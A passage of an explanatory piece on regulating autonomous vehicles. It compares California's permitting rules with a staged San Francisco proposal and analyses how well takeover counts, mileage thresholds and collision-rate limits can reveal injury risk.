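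A regulator could still collect the number of takeovers, because a sudden change is worth investigating, but it should not set a target for that number. A better measure is how often the system would have crashed without an operator. The regulator can estimate this by taking the actual collisions, subtracting those that takeovers caused, and adding those that takeovers prevented according to simulation. For Waymo in 2019, the estimate without operators is one contact every 133,000 miles, before subtracting any that takeovers caused, compared with one every 321,000 miles with operators.

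### Permits in stages

Singapore's stages mainly determine who may ride and whether they pay, and an operator stays aboard throughout. California's rules set conditions for removing the operator. So does the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a proposal from San Francisco's transport planning agency, SFCTA, which cannot issue such permits itself.

| | California rules | San Francisco proposal |
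|---|---|---|
| Testing with an operator | At least 50,000 miles for cars | At least 2 million miles; speeds up to 65 mph, at any hour and in any weather |
| First driverless stage | At least 50,000 more miles | At least 1 million miles; evenings only, up to 25 mph, mainly in quiet residential areas |
| Paid driverless service | After a further application | Three steps, with more vehicles, hours and roads at each |
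| Main evidence | A safety case, plus reported data | Mileage and limits on the rates of collisions and other events |

California's minimum of 50,000 test miles is too low to reveal much about injury risk. At the rate SFCTA uses for human drivers, 75 injuries per 100 million miles, that distance would produce about 0.04 injuries. A system ten times as dangerous would still have a 69% chance of injuring nobody. The state therefore depends on the safety case. The California DMV requires only a description of the evidence behind it, though it may ask outside experts to review the submission. The Center for Auto Safety's checklist also covers whether the safety case has passed an audit by independent experts.

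Two million miles is a better test but still a weak one. A fleet as safe as human drivers would expect 1.5 injuries over that distance, and it would stay within the limit with one injury but exceed it with two. If injuries happen independently, such a fleet has a 56% chance of passing, and a fleet twice as dangerous has a 20% chance. A company that failed could also keep driving until its rate fell. In the agency's worked example, an imaginary company called Omicron has one minor collision in its first 309,000 driverless miles, which puts it far over the limit. It returns to good standing a few months later by driving more miles without another collision.

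The agency acknowledges that its limits are placeholders and that the aim is to manage risk, not to prove safety. Small fleets and low speeds reduce the potential damage while evidence accumulates, which is a good reason to run trials in stages even when the statistics are weak. The agency also lets regulators consider the circumstances of a collision, provided they document their reasons.

The proposal has two weaknesses in its treatment of operators. Its collision limits for the first stage apply to the system and operator together, so a company with excellent operators could qualify to remove them. Counting the simulated collisions as well would correct this. The proposal also allows 65 mph with an operator aboard but only 25 mph in the first stage without one, which assumes that the operator is a strong safeguard at high speed. At 65 mph, a car travels 58 metres in the two seconds or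 so that a supervising driver may need to respond. Uber resumed testing at no more than 25 mph with two people aboard, which seems a more sensible start.

The agency also proposed a ceiling on disengagements of 500,000 per 100 million miles, or one every 200 miles. Even Nuro's rate was well below that, so the ceiling would put little pressure on the operators at any of the three companies in the table above. In any case, California has abolished the reports that would have supplied the disengagement figures.

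A trial must also be able to return to an earlier stage. The California DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions without cancelling its permit. According to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026), the DMV banned Waymo's vehicles from state freeways in November 2026 after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard". Grab's pause at certain junctions in Punggol was a similar but smaller restriction.

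A robotaxi can often take another road when a regulator closes one to it. A shuttle on a fixed route has fewer alternatives, and if it needs an operator at one junction, the operator has to be aboard for the whole trip. The company could change the route to avoid that junction, or keep the operator until the system has handled the junction safely many times without intervention.
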